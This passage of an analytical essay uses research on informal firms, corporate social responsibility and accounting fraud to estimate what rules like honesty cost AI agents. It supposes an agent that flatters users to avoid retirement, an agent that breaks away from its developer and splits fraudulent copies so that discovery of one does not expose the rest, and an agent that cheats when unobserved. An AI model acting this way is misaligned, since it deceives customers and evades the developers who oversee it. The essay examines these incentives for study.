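The 0.1 percent figure probably understates the model's popularity, because free ChatGPT users could not choose it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. Even so, most paying users had moved to newer models, and keeping an old model running takes computers and staff that a company could use for its replacement.

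GPT-4o stayed in use for another six months because users liked it, and a rule against resisting shutdown doesn't forbid being liked. Users liked it partly because it tended to agree with them. An agent could follow the shutdown rule and still make itself harder to retire by encouraging users to depend on it, for example by flattering them. A model under a strict honesty rule might therefore lose some of the user protests that could have kept it in use.

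## What firms lose by operating outside the law

An AI agent that broke away from its developer would have to do business without a legal name, its own bank account or access to courts. Billions of people already depend on businesses with some of these handicaps. These businesses, which economists call the *informal sector*, make or sell legal goods such as furniture or shoes, but they are unregistered and pay little tax. If working outside the law makes a business less profitable, these firms should be doing badly.

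*The Unofficial Economy and Economic Development* (La Porta and Shleifer, 2008) uses World Bank surveys to compare registered and unregistered firms in poor countries. The figures below come from the summary in *Informality and Development* (La Porta and Shleifer, 2014).

| | Informal firms | Registered firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 4 | 126 |
| Value added per employee (registered = 100) | 20 | 100 |
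| Run by someone with a college degree | 7% | 76% |
| Yearly growth in employment | 5% | 10% |
| Sell to large firms | 2% | 14% |

Informal firms add less value per employee than registered firms, and size alone doesn't explain the gap. In the median survey, they added only 21 percent as much per employee as small registered firms, though in Cameroon they added more. (Value added is sales minus spending on materials and energy.) The surveys covered workshops and small factories, and street sellers probably do worse.

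Informal firms seldom register later. On average, 91 percent of registered firms were registered from the start. If informal firms outnumber registered ones by ten to one, the other 9 percent would mean that fewer than one informal firm in a hundred had registered.

### Three explanations

The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto argued that many owners of informal businesses are capable people whom fees and paperwork keep out of the legal economy. If he is right, these owners lose a lot by operating outside the law and would register if doing so were cheap and easy.

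The economist Santiago Levy and the McKinsey Global Institute stress the money informal firms save by avoiding taxes and regulations. In their view, these savings let an unproductive firm take customers from a more productive one. Owners of informal firms told the World Bank that firms like theirs evade about 75 percent of their taxes.

La Porta and Shleifer think the main problem is management. In their view, most informal owners lack the skill to run a business that could afford taxes, so they sell crude goods to poor customers and barely compete with registered firms. Registered firms seem less sure that the competition is so weak, since about 13 percent of them named the practices of informal competitors as their biggest obstacle, the second most common answer after access to finance.

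Ulyssea (2018), in *Firms, Informality, and Development*, estimated how many Brazilian firms fit each explanation. In the model, firms of differing productivity decide whether to register and whether to hire workers off the books. Ulyssea fitted it to data on real firms, then removed the cost of registering and looked at what the informal firms would do. Ulyssea, Bobba and colleagues (2025), in *Informality*, a review of the research, give the results:

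| Type of informal firm | Share |
|---|---|
| Kept out by the cost of registering | 9.3% |
| Could survive if registered, but earns more by evading taxes and rules | 41.9% |
| Too unproductive to survive if registered | 48.8% |

Obeying the law would lower profits for about nine in ten of these firms, and close to half would have to shut. The sample contains only firms that had already chosen to avoid the law, so these shares are not strong evidence that it is expensive for firms in general to obey. The shares also depend on conditions in Brazil. *Financial Frictions and Firm Informality*, another model of the country, finds that they vary with how easily firms can borrow.

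More recent work on Brazil suggests that the prospects of informal and very small firms are less bleak. More than a third of the country's entrepreneurs in the top tenth by income run informal businesses. *Informality and Entrepreneurship in Brazil* (2026) models informality partly as a way for owners to learn the trade. In that model, cheaper registration has little effect on informality, while a tax cut for young registered firms reduces it more. People who start out under Brazil's simplified legal regime for tiny firms have less education and lower past earnings than founders of limited liability companies, yet nearly 20 percent of new limited liability companies in 2018 had moved up from that regime (Finamor, Garriga and colleagues, 2025).

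### Why the raw gap is misleading

Suppose a skilled owner can produce $100 a day if registered and $90 if not, while an unskilled owner can produce $20 or $18. Registration costs $5 a day in taxes and paperwork. The skilled owner registers and keeps $95 instead of $90, while the unskilled owner stays unregistered and keeps $18 instead of $15. A survey would find that unregistered firms produce 82 percent less than registered ones ($18 versus $100), although being unregistered lowers either owner's output by only 10 percent.

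Differences in skill could account for much of the real productivity gap between registered and unregistered firms. La Porta and Shleifer cite estimates that each extra year of a manager's schooling raises a firm's output by nearly 30 percent. If a degree takes four years, the difference in the share of managers with degrees means that managers of registered firms average about 2.8 more years of schooling, enough to make their firms twice as productive. The measured gap is fivefold, so everything else, including machinery, credit and the law itself, would account for the remaining factor of about 2.4. This estimate is rough, partly because better-educated managers may also be richer or better connected.

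A cleaner method is to take similar informal firms, get some of them to register, and see what happens to their profits.

### Paying firms to register

Suresh de Mel, David McKenzie and Christopher Woodruff tried to get unregistered firms in Sri Lanka to register. The firms had three employees and earned about $300 a month on average. Explaining the procedure and refunding the fees had no effect. The researchers then offered other firms money to register. About a fifth of eligible firms accepted a payment equal to between half a month's and one month's profit for the median firm, and about half accepted two months' profit.

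These payments come close to measuring the cost of a constraint directly. If a small firm can earn 5 percent a month on whatever it invests, a payment of two months' profit is worth 10 percent of its monthly profit from then on. The firms that accepted must have thought that operating legally would cost them no more than that. The firms that refused either wanted more or had some other reason.

The researchers followed the firms for up to 31 months. Average profits rose among those that registered, but mainly because a few firms grew a great deal. Ulyssea and colleagues report that registered firms were no more likely to have a business bank account or apply for a loan, and that they didn't pay more tax. The owners had apparently asked for compensation for taxes that they mostly never had to pay.

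In *Can Enhancing the Benefits of Formalization Induce Informal Firms to Become Formal?*, Benhassine, McKenzie and colleagues (2016) tested an offer of help instead of cash in Cotonou, the largest city in Benin. The government had just introduced a free legal status for small businesses that took one day to obtain. The researchers randomly divided 3,596 informal firms into four groups.

| Offer | Firms | Extra registrations after two years | Cost per extra registration |
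|---|---|---|---|
| None (2.3% registered anyway) | 1,197 | – | – |
| Visit from an adviser and help with forms | 301 | 9.6 points | $1,237 |
| The same, plus training and help opening a bank account | 899 | 13.0 points | $2,217 |
| All of that, plus help in tax disputes | 1,199 | 16.3 points | $1,678 |

The average firm in the trial earned $79 a month, so each extra registration cost the programme as much as a firm earns in 16 to 28 months. A leaflet alone had no effect. *Does Inducing Informal Firms to Formalize Make Sense?* (Benhassine, McKenzie and colleagues, 2018) finds that the programme cost more than the extra tax these firms will pay in a decade.

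Firms that registered because of the programme complained less of harassment over taxes. They also paid about $32 less in tax because of a temporary exemption. But they had no detectable gains in sales, profits, customers or employees, and they were no more likely to have a bank account. A quarter of the firms in the comparison group had an account, so being unregistered hadn't prevented them from getting one.

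The estimated effect of registration on profits is imprecise, ranging from a loss of two-thirds to a gain of 30 percent. Before the trial, registered firms in Cotonou earned $352 a month and informal ones $77, so an informal firm would have to more than quadruple its profits to catch up. Even a gain at the top of the estimated range would leave most of that gap in place, at least for firms this small and within two years.

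Most other trials also found no significant effect on sales, profits or employment. These results aren't conclusive, because most of the trials followed firms for three years or less. As Ulyssea and colleagues point out, the costs of registering begin at once, while any benefits might take much longer to appear.

In an experiment in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, offering firms free registration and a year of free accounting didn't get more of them to register, but a visit from a municipal inspector raised registration by 21 to 27 percentage points. Becker's model would predict this if the firms were informal because it was profitable.

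### What an outlaw agent would share with an informal workshop

Being unable to use the courts would probably be a bigger handicap for an AI agent than for a carpenter in Cotonou. Fewer than 10 percent of the informal business owners surveyed expected registration to give them a better legal claim to their property. Many live where officials are corrupt and the police are abusive, so they lose little by going without legal protection. An agent selling to companies in rich countries, however, would be competing with suppliers whose customers can sue if something goes wrong.

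*The Unofficial Economy in Africa* (La Porta and Shleifer, 2011) describes how firms manage without enforceable contracts or outside finance. They produce to order, sell for cash and don't advertise. An AI agent could similarly ask for payment in advance and buy its computing by the hour, but it would struggle with a six-month project that the customer pays for at the end.

Large customers also have reason to avoid informal suppliers because value-added tax makes those suppliers more expensive. Suppose the tax is 20 percent and a carpenter needs $50 of wood, plus $10 tax, to make a chair. A registered carpenter reclaims the $10, sells the chair for $100 plus $20 tax, and keeps $50. An unregistered carpenter can't reclaim the $10, so the wood costs $60. A household would pay $120 for the registered chair, so the unregistered carpenter can charge up to that and keep $60. A business would reclaim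 the $20 tax on a registered chair, so it will pay an unregistered carpenter no more than $100, which leaves $40. The carpenter therefore gains from evading the tax only when selling to households. The same would apply to an agent selling software, and business customers may also want proof of insurance and data protection.

Informal firms also have a reason to stay small. Most economic models of informality assume that operating illegally becomes more expensive as a firm grows, for example because inspectors are more likely to notice it. This rising expense could be the most serious handicap for an AI agent, since copying itself is its main way to grow. In a hypothetical case, each copy earns $10 a day honestly or $14 by fraud. Every fraudulent copy adds 0.01 percentage points to the daily chance of discovery, and discovery costs the operator $1,000 for each copy it runs. With more than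 40 copies, fraud earns less on average than honest work.

| Copies | Honest earnings per day | Fraud, after expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $130 |
| 40 | $400 | $400 |
| 70 | $700 | $490 |
| 140 | $1,400 | $0 |

A single fraudulent operation never brings in more than $490 a day, which an honest operator with 50 copies can beat. But a fraudster could split 100 copies into ten separate operations and make $1,300, compared with $1,000 honestly. Splitting up software costs almost nothing, whereas a workshop would need ten sets of tools and ten managers. The plan works only if the discovery of one operation doesn't expose the other nine, which it may do because copies of the same model behave alike.

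Of the handicaps that firms face outside the law, low skill is the least likely to carry over to unconstrained AI agents. An unconstrained agent is by definition as capable as the constrained one, and criminal AI services already resell mainstream models. If weak management explains most of the productivity gap between firms inside and outside the law, most of that gap is not evidence that unconstrained agents would be less productive.

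An AI agent operating outside the law may not depend on local customers either, though it is less clear whether that would help the agent or its legal competitors. Informal workshops survive partly because their customers can't afford anything better. An agent can look for customers worldwide, but it would have to compete everywhere with the best legal firms, some of which give their products away.

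### Registered firms that break some of the rules

A company's agent that cheats when nobody is looking is more like a registered firm that hires some of its workers off the books than like an informal workshop. The firm evades payroll taxes but keeps the benefits of legal status, and the agent likewise has the company's bank account, contracts and customers. None of the handicaps above would discourage such a firm unless it were caught.

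There is decent evidence that firms profit from employing workers off the books. Ulyssea and colleagues describe a study of nearly half a million random workplace inspections in Mexico for off-the-books workers at registered firms. After the inspections, some firms put those workers on the books, but others let them go. A year after a first inspection, formal employment was 11 percent lower than at similar firms without one, and the difference later settled at 15 percent. If employing everyone legally had been just as profitable, the firms would have had little reason to shrink.

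Competition can also push law-abiding firms towards cheating. When Peru lowered its import tariffs, the least productive informal firms closed, but registered firms cut costs by hiring more workers informally, and informality rose overall. After Brazil opened its markets to imports, registered plants were more likely to survive in regions with weak enforcement, probably because they could hire informally there.

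In Ulyssea's model of Brazil, stricter enforcement against off-the-books hiring lowers the profits of the least productive registered firms, while the most productive firms earn more over their lifetimes. Some of the least productive firms would then choose not to register at all.

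## Whether ethical firms earn more

Some companies go further than the law requires, for example by polluting less than their permits allow or by refusing to buy from suppliers that use child labour. If this restraint were expensive, these companies should earn less than their rivals. Researchers have studied the question since the early 1970s. *ESG and financial performance* (Friede, Busch and Bassen, 2015) combined the results of about 2,200 studies.

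Most of the studies use two numbers for each company. One measures social performance and is often an ESG (environmental, social and governance) rating, for which an agency scores companies on matters such as pollution, treatment of staff and gifts to charity. The other measures financial performance and may be an accounting figure, such as profit divided by assets, or a market figure based on the share price. The researchers then calculate the correlation between the two, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly.

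A meta-analysis averages the correlations from many studies, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. If a study of 900 companies finds a correlation of 0.05 and a study of 100 companies finds 0.25, the weighted average is 0.07. Many meta-analyses then correct for measurement error. A rating is only a rough guide to how a company behaves, and random errors in it make the correlation look weaker than it is. The corrected correlation is

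ρ = *r* / √(*r*_xx *r*_yy),

where *r* is the correlation as measured, and *r*_xx and *r*_yy are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of the variation in each that isn't random error.

### Averages from 2003 to 2026

*Corporate social and financial performance* (Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes, 2003) reported the best-known early figure, a corrected correlation of 0.36 between the two. Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh (2009) covered a much larger collection of studies. In the table, "variance explained" is the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in financial performance that is associated with differences in social performance.

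| Meta-analysis | Studies | Correlation as measured | Variance explained | Corrected correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlitzky and colleagues | 52 | 0.184 | 3.4% | 0.365 | 13.3% |
| Margolis and colleagues | 214 | 0.133 | 1.8% | – | – |
| Friede and colleagues | 1,902, some counted more than once | 0.108 | 1.2% | 0.150 | 2.3% |

A newer meta-analysis, *Demystifying the impact of moderators in the corporate sustainability performance* (2026), also finds a positive link, using 152 results from 82 studies.

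Part of the drop from 0.365 to 0.150 comes from a difference in the corrections. The 2003 paper's correction doubled the correlation, while the 2015 paper's raised it by about 40 percent. With the larger correction, the 2015 figure would have been about 0.21.

The rest of the drop comes from the choice of studies. Friede and colleagues included studies of investment funds, which find a weaker link. Among the 551 studies whose correlations they could check individually, the average correlation was 0.131 for companies and 0.055 for funds and other portfolios. They also included three meta-analyses of human capital (roughly, how skilled a company's people are), which cover about a tenth of the studies and have little to do with ethics.

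The review's most quotable finding is that roughly 90 percent of studies find a "nonnegative" link between ethics and earnings. This is weak evidence that ethical firms earn more, because a standard test would give a nonnegative result about 97.5 percent of the time even if there were no link. The review's simple count is more informative, with 48 percent of studies finding a positive link and only 7 percent a negative one.

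A correlation of 0.15 is small. Of two random companies, the one with better social performance will also be more profitable about 55 percent of the time. But the difference in profit could still be large. If the average company earns 6 percent a year on its assets, with a standard deviation of 8 points, a company whose social performance is one standard deviation above average would earn about 1.2 points more, or a fifth more profit. So it matters a great deal whether better social performance causes the higher profit.

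### Which comes first

Profitable companies can afford good works, so profits may lead to good conduct. Kurtz (2008), in *Corporate social and financial performance*, a summary of the 2003 paper, quotes its conclusion that each leads to the other in a "virtuous cycle". The 2026 meta-analysis finds that good conduct comes before higher profits and does not confirm the reverse. That is some evidence against the idea that companies are just spending what they have already earned, but it doesn't rule out a common cause, such as a capable new manager who fixes a factory's safety problems in the first year and its finances in the second.

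Berchicci and King (2020), in *Evidence on social and financial performance*, show how much the answer depends on the comparison. They start with six influential articles that appeared in one journal and used the same data sources. The earliest found a positive link between social and financial performance. Another found none after accounting for research spending, and a later one found that social performance pays only for companies that do little research. Berchicci and King then ran 3,200 versions of the analysis, based on the choices used in the six articles.

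Companies with better social performance earned more than other companies. But within the same company, financial performance tended to be worse in years when social performance was better. Both can be true. Suppose one company earns 11 percent in years when its social score is 7, and 9 percent when it is 9. Another earns 7 percent when its score is 3, and 5 percent when it is 5. The first company always has the higher score and earns more, but each company earns less in the years when its own score is higher.

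The year-to-year comparison comes closer to measuring what a constraint costs, because it holds many of a company's other qualities fixed. But it can miss benefits that come years after a company pays for an improvement.

Close shareholder votes offer another way to test whether ethical conduct raises profits. A proposal that wins 50.5 percent of the vote should come from much the same sort of company as one that wins 49.5 percent, so any later difference in profits should be due to the proposal's passing. Caroline Flammer (2015) used this method and found that share prices and profits rose at companies where social or environmental proposals narrowly passed. But *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (Bach and Metzger, 2019) found that management wins far more close votes than it loses. Managers may see a defeat coming and lobby for the last few votes, which would make the companies where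 proposals narrowly pass different from those where they narrowly fail. Bach and Metzger conclude that researchers can't routinely use close votes to establish causation.

### Missing studies and unreliable ratings

Journals may prefer studies that find an effect. According to Kurtz, the 2003 paper calculated that it would take as many as 1,000 unpublished studies with no effect to overturn its conclusion. But this kind of test shows only whether the link would disappear, and publication bias can also inflate a real link. Say the true correlation is 0.05 and every study covers 100 companies. If journals print all significant positive results and one in five of the others, the average published correlation will be about 0.09.

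*CSR and firm profitability* (Hirsch, Petersen and colleagues, 2023) examined 7,800 results from 512 studies and found a small positive link between the two, along with publication bias. The 2026 meta-analysis found no such bias, but with 152 results it was less likely to detect any. *How Does ESG Performance Affect Earnings?* (2025), a bachelor's thesis at Charles University in Prague, covers 44 recent studies of American and European companies. After correcting for publication bias, it found an average link between ESG performance and return on assets that was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

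The ratings are also unreliable. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their ratings of the same companies. If the disagreement is random, it lowers the measured correlation between conduct and financial performance, so a true correlation of 0.20 would be measured as about 0.15. But raters may also judge a company's conduct more favourably because the company is successful. Orlitzky and colleagues found higher correlations when they measured conduct by reputation, as one would expect if success improves people's opinions. Correcting for random error would then make the estimate worse, because it would enlarge a correlation that this bias had already inflated.

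### Charity and restraint

A company can also earn a high rating by giving money away, which isn't the same as keeping a constraint. A study of nearly 3,000 listed companies by Matthew Kotchen and Jon Jungbien Moon, described in Reason's *Companies That Do More Harm Also Do More Good*, found that many of the companies that did the most good also did the most harm.

A reputation for social responsibility can even make breaking the law cheaper. Hong and Liskovich (2015), in *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied companies that American prosecutors had pursued for bribing foreign officials. Companies with such a reputation paid about $2 million less in fines, and neither the nature of their bribes nor their cooperation explained the difference. In Becker's model, a smaller expected fine makes an offence more attractive.

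Something similar may happen inside a company. In an experiment that Chicago Booth reports, cheating rose by 53 percent when 29 percent of workers' wages went to good causes instead of to them. The researchers think doing good makes people feel entitled to misbehave. Some workers may also have cheated to make up for the lost pay.

*Strategic CSR* (Vishwanathan, van Oosterhout and colleagues, 2019) uses 344 studies to identify four ways in which social responsibility raises profits: a better reputation, favours returned by staff and customers, lower risk, and more innovation. A rule against lying could plausibly help with all of these except innovation. The average correlation between social responsibility and profit combines the effects of restraint with those of charity, recycling and staff training, so it doesn't isolate the value of honesty.

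### What a discovered fraud costs

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examines the 585 companies that the American stock market regulator pursued between 1978 and 2002 for misstating their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The damage to reputation, meaning the future income lost through lower sales and more expensive financing and contracts, was over 7.5 times as large, or about $176 million.

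For each dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus another $3.08. About 36 cents of the extra loss came from legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation. According to a University of Washington press release on an earlier version of the study, market value fell by an average of 41 percent. By these proportions, about a quarter of that fall would be the loss of the inflated value.

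These figures allow a rough version of Becker's calculation. If a company gains $1 from fraud when nobody notices and loses $3.08 when somebody does, fraud pays on average if

(1 − *p*) × $1 > *p* × $3.08,

which means that the chance of discovery *p* has to be below about 25 percent. If legal penalties were the only deterrent, fraud would pay up to a 74 percent chance of discovery.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated how often corporate fraud is detected by studying the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms. Its clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the books closely. Frauds then came to light more often at those companies than at others. If both groups had cheated equally often, the difference shows how much fraud normally stays hidden. The researchers concluded that only about one fraud in three comes to light, and that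 about 10 percent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in any given year. If the new auditors also missed some frauds, the detection rate is lower still.

If fraud has a one-in-three chance of being discovered, it loses a company 36 cents on average for every dollar it hopes to gain. That margin isn't wide, and the true loss may be smaller, because the regulator probably pursues the worst cases and the typical discovered fraud may do less damage to a company's reputation. But a dollar of inflated market value is worth less than a dollar to the company unless it sells shares at that price.

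Executives can profit from a fraud that harms their company. A chief executive who sells shares at the inflated price may keep the money, while the remaining shareholders bear most of the loss when the fraud is discovered. So the fact that many companies commit fraud doesn't show that fraud is profitable for them.

Comparing companies caught cheating with all other companies also makes honesty look much more profitable than it is, because the others include cheats who profited without being caught. Suppose 90 companies in 100 are honest and earn $10 million each, while the other ten cheat. A cheat earns $2 million if caught and $12 million if not. If a third of the cheats are caught, those companies earn about $8.1 million less than the average for the rest. But the average cheat, caught or not, earns only about $1.3 million less than an honest company.

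The reputational loss also depends on who was harmed. In 2005 Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. Customers and lenders apparently did not trust them less, since the pollution had harmed somebody else. Lying to customers or investors can drive away people a business depends on, but breaking into a stranger's computers may not. Whether a rule against such break-ins costs a company anything therefore depends more on how the courts punish them.

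### Shares that investors avoid

Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The Price of Sin*, found that shares in tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies returned roughly 3 percent a year more than comparable American shares. This seems to be evidence that unethical firms earn more. Pension funds and other institutions that have to protect their public image held fewer of these shares.

A company that investors shun can give its shareholders a high return and still be worse off, because raising capital becomes more expensive. If a company pays a dividend of $5 a share every year and investors want a return of 8 percent, they will pay $62.50 for a share. If many investors refuse to own it and the rest demand 11 percent, the price falls to $45.45. Whoever buys at that price earns a higher return, but only because they paid less for the same $5. To raise $100 million, the company now has to issue 2.2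 million shares instead of 1.6 million.

The extra return may also compensate investors for risk, since tobacco companies were in danger of ruinous lawsuits.

The same reasoning helps explain why ethical funds don't reliably beat the market even if ethical companies do well. Investors who know a company is well run will already have bid up its shares. *Does Sustainability Generate Better Financial Performance?*, by Atz, Van Holt and colleagues, surveys research from 2015 to 2020 and finds that returns on ESG investing were on average indistinguishable from conventional ones. *Do Corporate Sustainability and Sustainable Finance Generate Better Financial Performance?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) reports that 58 percent of the company studies found a positive link between sustainability and financial performance, but only 33 percent of the investment studies found better returns. The company studies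 are the relevant ones for estimating what a constraint costs.

### From listed companies to AI agents

Evidence from large listed companies suggests that a good ethical record doesn't usually go with lower profits, and that deceiving investors probably loses money on average. There is much less evidence that a company can raise its profits just by behaving better.

These companies have also survived long enough to be rated. A company that cheated and soon collapsed is unlikely to have a rating, as is an honest one that went bankrupt because its rivals cheated. Leaving out the failed cheaters makes dishonesty look safer than it is, leaving out the failed honest companies does the same for honesty, and nobody knows which effect is larger. AI agents are at a much earlier stage, when many that will later fail in either way may still be operating.

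A listed company can't easily abandon its name, factories or lenders, but an agent with no known owner may be able to open a new account within hours. The table applies the figures from accounting fraud to three kinds of cheat.

| What discovery takes away, per $1 of gain | Fraud pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|
| The $1, legal penalties and reputation | 25% |
| The $1 and legal penalties | 74% |
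| Only the $1 | 100% |

If one fraud in three is discovered, only the cheat in the top row would do better by being honest. A large developer whose agent cheats risks even more, because customers who learn that one copy lied to them have reason to distrust every other copy. If the developer takes in $10 billion a year, a $10,000 fraud by one copy loses money overall if it drives away more than a millionth of that revenue.
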